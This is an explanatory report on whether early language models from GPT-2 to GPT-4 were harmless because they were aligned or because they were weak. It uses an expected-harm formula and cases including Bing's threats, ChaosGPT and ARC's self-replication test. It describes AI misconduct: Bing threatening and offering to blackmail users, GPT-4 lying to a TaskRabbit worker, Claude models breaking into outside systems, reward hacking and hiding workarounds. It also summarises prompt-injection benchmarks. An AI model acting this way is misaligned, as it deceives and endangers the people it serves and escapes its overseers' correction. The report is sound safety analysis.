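# Capability or alignment: what determines how dangerous early language models are

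## What do capability, alignment and danger mean, and how do they combine?

A large language model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. People who study the dangers of these models ask about capability, which is what a model could do, and alignment, which concerns what it tries to do. A model can be harmless because it never attempts harm or because it attempts harm but is not capable enough to cause it, and an observer who sees only the results cannot tell which.

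The difficulty is greatest for the early language models, from GPT-2, which the American company OpenAI released in 2019, to GPT-4, which it released in 2023. They wrote text and code on request, and people did not yet routinely leave them to act on their own for hours. Ending the early period at GPT-4 is a convention, but models have changed a lot since then. *Alignment Risk Update*, a safety assessment that the AI developer Anthropic published in April 2026, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours or days, though not with full reliability. The early models did not lead to a catastrophe, and estimating how much their alignment contributed to that requires a few defined terms and one multiplication.

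### The terms

*Capability* is what a model can do when it is trying and has good prompts and the right equipment. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines a capability as something a model would usually succeed at if it tried, unfavourable circumstances aside. So a model that can find a security flaw when an expert sets up the job has that capability, even if no customer ever asks for it. A poor score on a careless test is weak evidence that a model lacks the capability.

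*Alignment* is the degree to which a model tries to do what its developers and users intend, within the limits they set. Suppose a programmer asks a coding model to repair a program, and the model deletes the tests that the program fails. This raises the score but leaves the program broken, so the model is to that extent misaligned. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task by exploiting the grading instead of doing the work. The forum post *when is misalignment just a bug* also distinguishes the objective people intend from the metric they provide, and says a system should reliably follow the objective across the situations where people deploy it. Developers and users can want different things, though. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that a model aligned with its developer may refuse a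 user's instruction, which leaves the user with less control over it.

"Trying" can mean simply that a model's outputs work towards a result, whether or not the model has wishes. Anthropic has since adopted a definition of misalignment, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Anthropic Risk Report*, that applies to a computation inside the model in a given context. The computation is misaligned if it could plausibly influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the document that sets out how the model should behave. Under this definition, a model can be misaligned even if its behaviour has shown no problems so far, which a purely behavioural definition would rule out.

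*Propensity* is how often a model attempts a given kind of behaviour in a given kind of situation. If a model tries to get round a permissions error in 3 cases out of 100 (an invented figure), its propensity for that act in that situation is 3%. Propensity depends on the situation as well as the act. To measure the situation's effect, *Propensity Inference* (2026) gathered more than 600,000 samples from 23 models in 11 test environments and estimated how much each of 12 features of the environment changed the rate of unsanctioned behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines misalignment as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. On that definition, "alignment" is shorthand for many propensities, and one model can have both good and bad ones.

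*Access* is the set of tools, permissions and autonomy that people give a model. The same model has little access in a chat window and a great deal when a company lets it run commands on its servers overnight. People sometimes grant access by accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems belonging to outsiders during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a misconfiguration had left the models connected to the open internet.

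*Misuse* is harm that a person intends and a model helps cause. For example, a fraudster might have a model write convincing emails to a bank's customers. *Loss of control* is harm from a model's own actions that its operators did not intend and cannot stop or reverse in time. In one example, so far hypothetical, a model copies itself to outside computers and does damage from there after its operators try to shut it down.

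Official definitions of loss of control differ in how severe the situation must be. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models defines it as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, 2025). The *International AI Safety Report* reserves the phrase for scenarios in which systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. One act of disobedience in a laboratory meets neither definition, and *SysAdmin* (2026), which tests models for power-seeking, explicitly distinguishes such isolated acts from loss of control.

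Much everyday harm from AI falls outside both terms. A model that misreads a drug dose has made an honest mistake, and Anthropic's April assessment excludes honest mistakes, along with intentional misuse. Honest mistakes are not entirely separate from misalignment, though. Thezvi relays AI safety researcher Nate Soares's point that a well-meaning model that is sloppy about starting copies of itself, or about training a new model, could produce a misaligned system by incompetence alone.

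### Four kinds of model and one clean record

Capability and alignment are both matters of degree, but cutting each in two gives a table that shows the difficulty.

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Does not attempt serious harm and could not bring it off. Record: no serious harm. | Attempts serious harm and fails. Record: no serious harm. |
| Strong | Could bring off serious harm and does not attempt it. Record: no serious harm. | Attempts serious harm and sometimes succeeds. Record: serious harm. |

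Weak models do no serious harm, whether they are aligned or misaligned. Someone who already knows that a model is weak therefore learns nothing about its alignment from the fact that it has done no serious harm. People often call a model safe because it could not cause such harm even if it tried. This inability argument can be a good one, but it applies equally to aligned and misaligned weak models.

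A more detailed record would help, because a misaligned weak model leaves failed attempts behind. A developer might find them, but only by reading the logs and recognising the attempts. If a model loses track of what it is doing after three steps, its logs will often be too muddled to show the evidence of a plan that a more capable model would leave.

The table would be less useful if capability and alignment always moved together, because two of its cells would be empty. Some evidence suggests that they don't. *VirtualCrime* (2026) put models through simulated crimes and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 executed each turn almost equally well but differed widely in their propensity for what the paper calls over-harm. *PropensityBench* (2025) likewise reports that general capability is largely decoupled from propensity. These results come from artificial settings and recent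 models, so they show that capability and alignment can diverge but not much about how the two are usually related. *VirtualCrime* warns that choosing a model as "safer" because it scores lower on dangerous tasks does nothing to change its propensity, and that further training or better software around the model can supply the missing ability. In the table, this would move a misaligned model from the weak cell down to the strong one.

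### The arithmetic of expected harm

The table sorts models into kinds. To compare them, or to forecast anything, one needs quantities:

expected harm = number of uses × chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds × size of the harm

Expected harm is the average over many repetitions, so an expected harm of 0.01 means an average of one such harm per hundred runs of the same history. The chance that the model attempts the harm is a propensity. The chance that it succeeds depends on its capability, its access and any safeguards in place.

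Developers reason this way in practice. Because a model causes harm only if it attempts a harmful action and the attempt succeeds, Anthropic's April assessment separately estimates the risk that Mythos Preview would attempt any of the actions in question and the risk that an attempt would get past the company's monitoring and security. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a statement of research aims, similarly uses tests of capability to assess the hazard and tests of propensity to assess how likely the capability is to cause harm. It adds that the science of both is still at an early stage.

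Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which followed in August, argues separately that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that the company would probably mitigate any catastrophic harm from it. The blog post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* goes through the formal model behind those claims. In the wording that thezvi quotes, the model multiplies the probability of occurrence, the expected harm given occurrence, and the fraction of that harm which goes unmitigated to get each kind of risk. Thezvi complains that this is an accounting identity, which is true by construction and helps only if someone can measure the terms. The simpler formula above has the same limitation, but it does show how far an error in one factor can outweigh a success in another.

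Two examples make this concrete. All the numbers in them are invented.

Model A attempts serious harm in 1 task out of every 1,000 and succeeds in 1 attempt out of a million. Model B attempts it in 1 task out of 10,000 and succeeds in 1 attempt out of 100. Over a billion tasks, A makes a million attempts and succeeds once, while B makes 100,000 attempts and succeeds 1,000 times. B is ten times better than A when judged by attempt rate, but it does a thousand times as much damage if each success is equally bad. To do as little damage as A with its abilities unchanged, B would have to attempt harm in only 1 task out of 10 million. That rate is ten thousand times lower than A's, because B is ten thousand times more likely to succeed when it tries.

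Invented or not, such small rates are the kind that matter at scale. Anthropic's monitoring caught Mythos Preview being dishonest about a forbidden workaround, or trying to make one harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of completions. That is under two in a million, and a billion completions at that rate would still contain up to 2,000 cases. (Anthropic found no evidence that a hidden goal lay behind them.)

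Suppose two forecasters disagree about alignment. The pessimist thinks models attempt serious harm in 1 task in 100, while the optimist thinks they do so in 1 in 100,000. Each predicts the number of harms over a million tasks, first for a weak model and then for a stronger one.

| Attempt rate assumed | Harms expected if 1 attempt in a million succeeds | Harms expected if 1 attempt in 100 succeeds |
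|---|---|---|
| Pessimist: 1 in 100 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Optimist: 1 in 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.1 |

In both columns the pessimist expects a thousand times as much harm as the optimist. For the weak model this makes no practical difference, because both predict no disasters. If attempts succeed or fail independently, the chance of a clean record over the million tasks is about 99% on the pessimist's view and 99.999% on the optimist's, so waiting to see what happens couldn't settle the argument. With the stronger model, the pessimist expects a hundred disasters and the optimist most likely none, so a million tasks without a disaster would almost rule out the pessimist's view. Two people can therefore disagree widely about how hard alignment is and still both be right in forecasting that weak models will cause no disasters.

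Real rates are hard to pin down, partly because they depend on which transcripts are counted. Anthropic found three of its four break-ins by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, a rate of 1 in 47,000. It then did a more thorough search of roughly 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found only the same four incidents, or about 1 in 120 million. The second rate is more than two thousand times lower, mostly because it counts transcripts in which a break-in could hardly have occurred. Anyone who multiplies an attempt rate by a number of uses therefore has to take both from the same kind of situation.

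### Where capability enters

Capability affects all four factors in the formula, including the chance that a model attempts harm, so that chance doesn't depend on alignment alone.

Capability clearly affects how often a model succeeds at what it attempts. It also affects how much harm the model can do when it succeeds. A model that can take over a single badly defended laptop is less dangerous than one that can take over a hospital's network, even if both succeed equally often.

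Capability also affects how people use a model. They use a capable model more and give it more access because it is more useful to them. Anthropic's April assessment describes two cases. If models could not reliably carry out complex technical work, and people reviewed everything closely, the company would consider serious harm of the kind it was assessing very unlikely. If models routinely ran large technical projects with very little oversight, as a senior employee might, the risk would be higher, and would also depend on how prone the models were to bad behaviour and how well people monitored them. The weak model in the first case is safe both because it cannot do much and because nobody has reason to leave it alone with anything important. This dependence on a model's surroundings is one reason some researchers deny that safety is a property of the model.

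Even the chance of an attempt depends on capability as well as alignment, because a model has to be able to form a plan before it can attempt one. *SysAdmin* reproduces a list of the capabilities that researchers think loss of control would need, including deception and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of what it is and what position it is in. The accompanying list of propensities includes deceptive alignment, in which a model conceals that its aims differ from its developer's. Deception therefore appears as both an ability and a tendency. A model without the ability will score zero on the tendency, so that score does not show that its training worked. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) separates motive from capability, listing self-preservation and power-seeking under motive, and autonomy, cyber offence and help with weapons of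 mass destruction under capability. This separation is sound in principle, but when a weak model is tested, a missing motive and a missing ability can both result in a score of zero.

Suppose a new version of a model has the same attempt rate as the old one, but the number of uses, the chance of success and the size of a typical harm each double. Expected harm then rises eightfold, even though no measure of alignment has changed. Alignment can also affect the other factors, since people may give more access to a model that behaves well.

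Safeguards reduce the chance that a model's attempt to cause harm succeeds. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* points out that perfect alignment with the developer would be sufficient for control but not necessary, because people might keep a misaligned model in check by other means. Whether a safeguard suffices depends on the model it has to contain, so one that stops every attempt by Model A may stop few of Model B's. The paper notes that experts dispute whether any safeguard could suffice for highly capable systems.

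The chance of success also has to be measured on the attempts a model would really make, but testers usually measure it on tasks they have chosen themselves. Suppose that harm is impossible in half of Model B's tasks, and that an attempt works 2 times in 100 in the other half. A tester who samples the tasks evenly will report an average of 1 in 100. If B attempts harm at random, that average is correct and B causes 1,000 harms in a billion tasks. If B makes all of its 100,000 attempts in the half where they can work, it causes 2,000. Telling a good opportunity from a bad one is itself a capability, so this error grows as models improve.

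### When a person makes the attempt

In misuse the intention comes from a human being, and the formula changes accordingly:

expected extra harm from misuse = number of harmful requests × chance that the model helps × uplift × size of the harm

Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. If a would-be attacker had a 1% chance of success with a search engine and has a 1.5% chance with the model, the uplift is the half a percentage point that the model added. The number of harmful requests depends on how many people want to use the model to do harm and have access to it.

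Alignment matters in this formula only through one narrow behaviour, refusing harmful requests. To refuse, a model must recognise that a request is harmful, which is partly a capability, and keep to its developer's limits even when the user wants otherwise. Refusal can also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. *The Singapore Consensus* mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users disguised the request, a flaw discovered only after release.

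A weak model that never refuses to help with a crime can do less harm than a strong model that almost always refuses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10,000 people ask each model for help with the same crime. The strong model refuses 99 requests out of 100 and raises the chance of success by 1 in 1,000 for each person it helps, which leads to 0.1 extra crimes on average. The weak model helps everyone but raises each person's chance by only 1 in a million, which leads to 0.01 extra crimes, a tenth as many.

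The same model can be dangerous under both formulas. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit serious software flaws, apparently out of concern about misuse. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (Verma and Tkeshelashvili, 2026) argues that policymakers should approach the same model through loss of control. Both concerns involve the same skill, but they call for different evidence. Assessing misuse requires knowing who can reach the model, how often it refuses, and how much it adds to what those people could already do. For loss of control, we need to know what the model attempts when nobody has asked for harm, and what stands in its way. A long record of refusals is therefore relevant to misuse, but it is little evidence of whether the model would attempt harm unprompted.

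## Were early language models harmless because they were aligned?

Alignment mostly does not explain why early language models did little harm. GPT-2 and the first version of GPT-3 were not trained to refuse harmful requests, so something else must have limited the harm they did. Their successors did have such training, and it changed what they would write. Yet in early 2023 one chatbot threatened its users and another accepted the goal of destroying humanity, and neither did much damage. The factor that limited the harm differed from case to case.

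### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 in the post *Better language models and their implications*. The model had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The company worried that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. These are all forms of misuse, and the company did not list loss of control among its concerns.

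OpenAI therefore published only a small version at first, with 124 million parameters, in February. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes the rest of this "staged release". A version with 355 million parameters came out in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement. OpenAI wanted the delay to give it time to study the risks and everyone else time to get used to distrusting text online.

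Nothing in GPT-2's training taught it to refuse, so in the misuse formula, the chance that the model helps was close to 1. OpenAI called it "chameleon-like" because it adapted to the style and content of whatever text a user started it with. A user who started it with a hateful tirade could expect more hateful text. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained it further on extremist writing and found that it picked up the nuances of an ideology fairly quickly.

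One could argue that GPT-2 was aligned in a weak sense because it had no aims that could conflict with anyone's. This may partly explain why it never attempted harm unprompted, though it also had no tools to act with. Neither was a result of alignment work, and a model without aims will still write spam if a spammer prompts it to.

Few spammers seem to have tried using GPT-2. Solaiman and colleagues monitored forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. They found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, which they attributed to press coverage, but the discussion had declined by mid-May and the people involved showed little technical understanding. The researchers found no clear sharing of malicious code and no large-scale misuse. They acknowledged that they could have missed misuse by governments and sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe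 than amateurs on a public forum.

Many readers found GPT-2's writing credible, so quality was not the main obstacle to misuse. In a Cornell University study that the same report describes, readers rated fake news from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time, and fake news from the two larger versions around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to real *New York Times* articles. But a person had first picked the most readable three or four outputs out of every 20. It was still difficult to get consistently convincing messages from GPT-2 without much human supervision, which mattered for spam because spam is profitable only if it is cheap to produce. GPT-2 therefore gave little help with most of the uses that OpenAI had feared, and few people who wanted to cause harm had the skill to get even that much.

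### GPT-3 in 2020

OpenAI first offered GPT-3, a larger and more fluent successor, in June 2020. The paper that introduced it listed misinformation, spam, phishing, fraudulent essay writing and abuse of legal processes among the model's possible misuses (quoted in DevPath's *Navigating Risks*). In *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, McGuffie and Newhouse (2020) examined the model for risks related to violent extremism.

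This time customers could use the model only through an API, a connection that lets outside software send text to a model on the developer's own computers. OpenAI began with a private beta and promised to cut off anyone who used the model for harassment, spam, radicalisation or astroturfing (faking grassroots support). By September, it had received tens of thousands of applications (OpenAI, 2020).

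GPT-3 had about as few safeguards as GPT-2. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI concedes that it first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artifact and did not filter toxic text out of the training data as aggressively as it might have. OpenAI later fine-tuned a set of models, called InstructGPT, to follow users' intentions. Developers overwhelmingly preferred these to the original, partly because they stayed on task. The original GPT-3 was thus not especially good at doing what its users wanted, whether or not they meant harm.

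By March 2022 OpenAI had detected and stopped hundreds of actors misusing its language models, often in ways the company had not prepared for. It had worried most about influence operations, meaning organised political deception, and had capped the length of outputs to make long misleading articles harder to produce. The caps had little effect on violations of its rules. OpenAI had underestimated other misuses, including spam for dubious medical products and the role-playing of racist fantasies.

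The number of harmful requests was therefore well above zero, and the model had not been trained to refuse them. OpenAI's staff and software blocked misuse by reviewing what customers planned to build, limiting how much they could generate and closing accounts. These safeguards were outside the model and would have worked the same way on a badly misaligned one. OpenAI could also act only on the misuse it noticed, so "hundreds" is a minimum.

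GPT-3's skill was also uneven. Researchers at Georgetown University tested it on disinformation tasks. According to CSET's *It's the worry that creeps in whenever people write about GPT-3*, it was most useful for extreme headlines, and its results were more mixed when it wrote longer stories without human help.

### Bing's threats

Microsoft launched a chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. It ran partly on GPT-4, which OpenAI released to the public a month later. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes a good deal of safety work. Teams had been trying to provoke harmful answers from GPT-4 since the late summer of 2022, and they tested the Bing product the same way before its preview. Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, screened inputs and outputs, and Microsoft gave the model standing instructions on how to behave.

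Within days the chatbot was threatening people. Time's *Bing's AI Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* (2023) reports that it called Marvin von Hagen, a student who had published its confidential rules, a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality". It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, then deleted the messages. Fox Business' *Microsoft AI chatbot threatens to expose personal info* reports that when von Hagen accused the chatbot of bluffing, it denied this and claimed it could report him to the authorities and expose his personal information. An earlier Microsoft chatbot called Sydney had already rattled users months before, according to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*.

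The chatbot carried out none of its threats. It could search the web and write text to its user. Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week of testing, mentions sending email and booking flights only as features that users had requested. Von Hagen told *Time* that the tool's capabilities were too limited for him to feel at risk. In this report's terms, Bing's lack of access was his first protection. A model that can write a threat can also write a damaging email to someone's employer, but Bing had no way to send one.

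It is harder to judge how much misalignment the threats reveal. Microsoft said that chats of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and that it sometimes answered in the tone people used with it. If so, the chatbot was playing a part suggested by the conversation and might never have acted on its words. Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, called it a "warning shot", a system connected to the internet that was clearly not doing what its makers wanted. The two views are compatible. Microsoft did not intend its search engine to threaten customers, so the behaviour was misaligned whatever caused it, but the threats are poor evidence that the chatbot planned to carry them out.

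Microsoft's quickest remedy, announced in a second post in the same series, was to limit conversations to five exchanges per session and 50 per day. This reduced the number of harmful attempts by preventing long conversations, where the model misbehaved most, but did not make the model better aligned in such conversations.

### ChaosGPT

Auto-GPT was a free program that let a language model break a goal into steps and carry them out one after another. In April 2023 a user set up a version called ChaosGPT, told it that it was destructive and power-hungry, and instructed it to destroy humanity, dominate the world and become immortal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, it ran on GPT-3.5, a model between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and could browse the web, read and save files, run code and exchange messages with other GPT agents.

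Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* reports that ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapon, found a news article about a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It asked a second agent, also running on GPT-3.5, to research deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused on peace. ChaosGPT tried and failed to persuade it, then went back to searching by itself. At the time of the article, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world was two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

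A person supplied the intention, so this was attempted misuse, though surely half in jest. The helper's answer suggests that GPT-3.5 had learned to turn down some harmful requests. The main agent ran on the same kind of model, but it accepted the goal once the user had written it into its role. Even then, The Decoder reports that it meant to manipulate people only within the law, which may also have been a result of its training. Refusal affected one step of the plan, but it is hard to believe that a more obliging helper would have brought ChaosGPT any closer to a nuclear weapon. It had more access than Bing and an explicit instruction to do harm, and it failed because it was not capable of anything like the task.

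### GPT-4's replication test

The most systematic evidence on capability comes from a test that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ran before GPT-4's release in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, published with the model to describe its risks and tests, reports the result. ARC tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and gather resources without human direction, which it would have to do to keep running outside its developer's control.

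ARC ran GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program, running on a rented server with a small amount of money, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself harder to stop. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing another language model on a new server, making sensible long-range plans, hiding traces of its activity, and hiring people online for small jobs. ARC found GPT-4 ineffective at replicating by itself, and OpenAI concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of doing so.

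In one famous episode, the model had a worker on the hiring site TaskRabbit solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and lied when the worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example* explains that people helped the model when it got stuck on things that seemed fairly trivial, so the episode is weaker evidence of independent cunning than readers may have assumed. The testers were deliberately looking for abilities just beyond what models at the time could manage alone.

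ARC tested several early versions of GPT-4 but did not have the final one, and could not train the model further for the task. The released model could handle longer texts and solved some problems better, and weaknesses in both areas had held the earlier versions back. OpenAI accepted that a reliable judgement would need more experiments. ARC's finding is still strong enough to explain why no copy of GPT-4 was operating outside human control in 2023. But it is almost no evidence that the model was aligned, because ARC was testing what the model could do when directed to try, and the model lied when the task called for it.

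The test is also relevant to Bing, which ran on GPT-4. The chatbot didn't send spiteful emails because it had no access to email. If Microsoft had given it an email account and a server, it might have sent some, but given ARC's result, it's unlikely that anyone would have lost control of it for long.

### Which explanation fits?

If an early language model was not aligned and still caused no serious harm, that counts against the view that alignment made these models harmless. Comparing the cases side by side makes this easier to see.

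| Case | Trained to refuse? | Harmful behaviour | Tools | Main limit on harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | No | Continued any text | None | Small uplift, few skilled misusers |
| GPT-3, as first offered | No | Helped with spam and abuse | None of its own | Small uplift, OpenAI's control over users |
| Bing | Some safety measures | Threatened users | Web search | No means of acting |
| ChaosGPT | Yes, in part | Accepted a destructive goal | Web, files, code, Twitter | Too little skill |
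| GPT-4 in ARC's test | Varied by version | Attempted the tasks it was set | Code, money, a server | Too little skill |

Refusal training cannot explain why early language models in general were harmless, because the first two models had none. It did make a difference in GPT-4. OpenAI compared an early version that could follow instructions with the released version, which it had trained further to be helpful and harmless. When asked for help with money laundering or for recruitment messages for terrorists, the early version complied and the released version declined. OpenAI judged the released version much safer in most cases, but said its protections were "limited and remain brittle in some cases".

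Without those refusals, GPT-4 would probably have led to more hate speech, harassment and petty crime, but not to a catastrophe. Experts found that it shortened their research on weapons of mass destruction, in some cases by several hours. But its answers were often too vague to use, or wrong in ways that would have delayed an attacker, and anyone building a weapon would also have needed materials and equipment that are hard to get. It was also no better than existing tools at breaking into computer systems.

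Limited access to tools explains the Bing case and why GPT-2 did nothing on its own. It can't account for ChaosGPT or ARC's agent, which had the tools and still failed. Low capability explains both failures, and it is the best single explanation for why nothing catastrophic happened in these years.

Limited capability is a weaker explanation for why early models did little harm through disinformation. GPT-2 could produce fake news that readers believed. Studies that OpenAI cites in the system card found that political appeals by models like GPT-3 were nearly as persuasive as those written by people. If propagandists had lacked only convincing text, AI disinformation should have become a problem in 2019 or 2020.

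Propagandists more often lack a way to distribute text without being caught. Solaiman and colleagues point out that platforms look beyond a message's words to how many accounts share an internet address, how fast they post and whom they are connected to. These defences predate GPT-2 and work equally well against human writers. Phishing has a similar limit. The experts who tested GPT-4 found that it drafted realistic messages when given background on a target, but struggled to find targets. In both cases the model improved a part of the job that was already fairly easy, so the uplift stayed low even though the writing was good.

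A shortage of motivated misusers probably helped as well, at least with GPT-2, but this explanation has the weakest evidence. Most of it comes from public forums, where a competent intelligence service would not plan its campaigns. Staged release also explains less than one might expect. It could hold back misuse for nine months at most, and even during that time OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*.

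### The harm that did happen

Early language models did cause some harm. The most common harm was probably false statements, which came from incompetence. EPIC's *Misinformation, Scams, and the Glut of Garbage Content Is Going to Explode* describes a chatbot that assigned a basketball player to a team he had never played for and a Bing chatbot that made up a conspiracy linking Tom Hanks to Watergate. Nobody wanted these answers, and nothing suggests that the models were pursuing a goal by giving them. Greater capability reduces such errors. On OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 at avoiding false claims about the world. However, OpenAI warned that errors may become more dangerous as they become rarer, because users who have found a model reliable stop checking it.

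The medical spam and the racist role-play were misuse, and the spam is the closest thing to fraud in OpenAI's account of those years. Bing's threats, by contrast, were a small but real harm from a misaligned model. Some users had provoked the chatbot, but many of the people it threatened were just trying out a search engine.

OpenAI's original forecast also came true for spam, though late. OODA Loop's *OpenAI helps spammers plaster 80,000 sites with messages that bypassed filters* describes a campaign that used a later OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, to write individual advertisements for dubious marketing services. The campaign ran for four months before an outside security firm alerted OpenAI, which closed the account. Training a model to refuse does not help much against this kind of misuse, because a request for one advertisement looks ordinary and the harm comes from sending 80,000 advertisements.

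### Two lessons from GPT-2

People have disagreed about what to conclude from the GPT-2 episode since OpenAI's announcement. KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) discussed the accusation that the company was trying to generate hype. The online magazine The Gradient ran essays on both sides. *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* argued that developers have to consider how others will misuse what they publish, while *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* objected to withholding the model and noted a flurry of press coverage about research "too dangerous to release".

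Sceptics who say that OpenAI raised a false alarm, and that later warnings should be taken less seriously, have a point about timing. By November 2019, Solaiman and colleagues themselves wrote that threats from less skilled actors were not as immediate as they had thought. But OpenAI had said only that misuse was possible, without predicting a disaster. It called its decision an experiment and added that it was "not sure that it is the right decision".

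One quiet year is weak evidence against a warning of that sort. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cautious developer puts the chance of serious misuse after a release at 1 in 20, and a sceptic puts it at 1 in 1,000. The developer expects no serious misuse 95% of the time and the sceptic 99.9% of the time, so a quiet outcome favours the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.05. Even if the developer's estimate is right, 19 out of 20 such warnings will look alarmist afterwards. Showing that the estimate is too high would take a long run of failed warnings, and GPT-2 is only one case.

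The opposite lesson, that caution was right given what was known, is easier to defend. OpenAI could delay the release and still publish the model later, but it could not take the model back once it was out. It used the time to study how people were using the smaller versions and how well software could detect their output. A classifier it built identified text from the full model with about 95% accuracy. Others followed OpenAI's example. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* mentions that Hugging Face and the developers of a similar model called GROVER also held back their large versions.

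None of that shows that the delay prevented any harm. If few people were able and willing to misuse the model, and it would have helped them little, an immediate release would probably have been uneventful too. The delay also meant that outside researchers had to wait or depend on OpenAI's choice of partners. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommends letting a neutral body choose who gets early access, because auditors who depend on the developer may fear losing that access if they publish unflattering results.

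OpenAI's caution with GPT-2 was reasonable mainly because it had few downsides and the company knew so little about the risks. In February 2019, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not measured how much the model would help a spammer or a propagandist. Anthropic had far more information when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, since it already knew the model was skilled at hacking.

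## How can weakness pass for safety in a test?

Developers now test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, which should be more informative than waiting to see whether harm occurs. But people can mistake inability for unwillingness when a model passes a test, just as they can when a model has caused no harm in use. Weakness can raise a safety score in at least six ways, and each needs a different check.

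### The attempt fails and nobody counts it

Many tests record only whether the harm occurred. *RedTeamCUA* (Liao, Jones and colleagues, 2025) also recorded attempts by computer-use agents, which are models that operate a computer for a user by clicking and typing. Each of its 864 tests gave the agent an ordinary job, such as installing a program with help from a web page, and planted an attacker's instruction on that page. A script checked whether the attack worked, and a second model read each run to judge whether the agent had tried to carry it out.

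OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to do what the attacker wanted in 92% of the tests and succeeded in 66%. The gap was widest when the attacker wanted private files from the user's computer. On a copy of a web forum, none of the seven agent set-ups stole any, so a test that measured only outcomes would have given all seven a perfect score. But GPT-4o tried in 88% of those tests, while OpenAI's Operator, the most cautious agent, tried in 8%.

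*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap with agents that browse the web. Depending on the model, the agents began to follow a planted instruction in 16% to 86% of tests, but achieved the attacker's goal in at most 17%. The abstract of the published version calls this "security by incompetence".

Some widely used benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) can score weakness as safety. AgentHarm asks agents to do harmful tasks with several steps, and its main score depends on how much of each task the agent completes. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a failed attempt therefore counts as safe. Of the 18 models they compared, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, had the best AgentHarm score, 0.89 out of 1, and the second-lowest score on a set of hard science questions. But weak models don't always score well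 on AgentHarm. Mistral-Nemo did even worse on the science questions and scored only 0.35.

The check is to read what the model did in each run and count attempts, failures and refusals separately.

### The model misses its opportunity

Counting attempts does not help if the model is too weak to get as far as making one. Suppose a model working as an office assistant finds one email saying that a manager will shut it down on Friday and another revealing that the manager is having an affair. To blackmail the manager, the model would have to connect the two. A model that summarises each email and then loses track of it will not attempt blackmail, even if it would have done so had it understood its situation. Testers can check for this by asking the model afterwards what was going to happen on Friday and who had something to hide, then excluding the runs in which it didn't know.

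An agent can also seem safe because it never reaches the attack. Liao and colleagues noticed that GPT-4o often failed to find the page with the planted instruction, so in their main tests they started every agent on that page. They then took 50 of the attacks that had worked most often and made the agents find the page themselves. All 50 had succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it started on the page, but only 25 succeeded when it had to find it. In the other 25 runs, it never reached the page in 15, began the attacker's task but could not finish it in 7, and ignored the instruction in 3.

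Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model, also fell for 25 of the 50 attacks. It recognised the other 25 and kept to the user's task. Both models have an attack success rate of 50%, but incompetence explains 22 of the 25 failed attacks on the older model and none of those on Opus 4.6.

Weak models also give answers that nobody can interpret. On InjecAgent, another test with planted instructions, Wang and colleagues found that between 38.7% and 100% of answers were valid, depending on the model. Counting every invalid answer as safe, instead of as a successful attack, would raise the safety score of the model with the fewest valid answers by 61 percentage points. Reporting the score both ways shows how much it depends on this choice.

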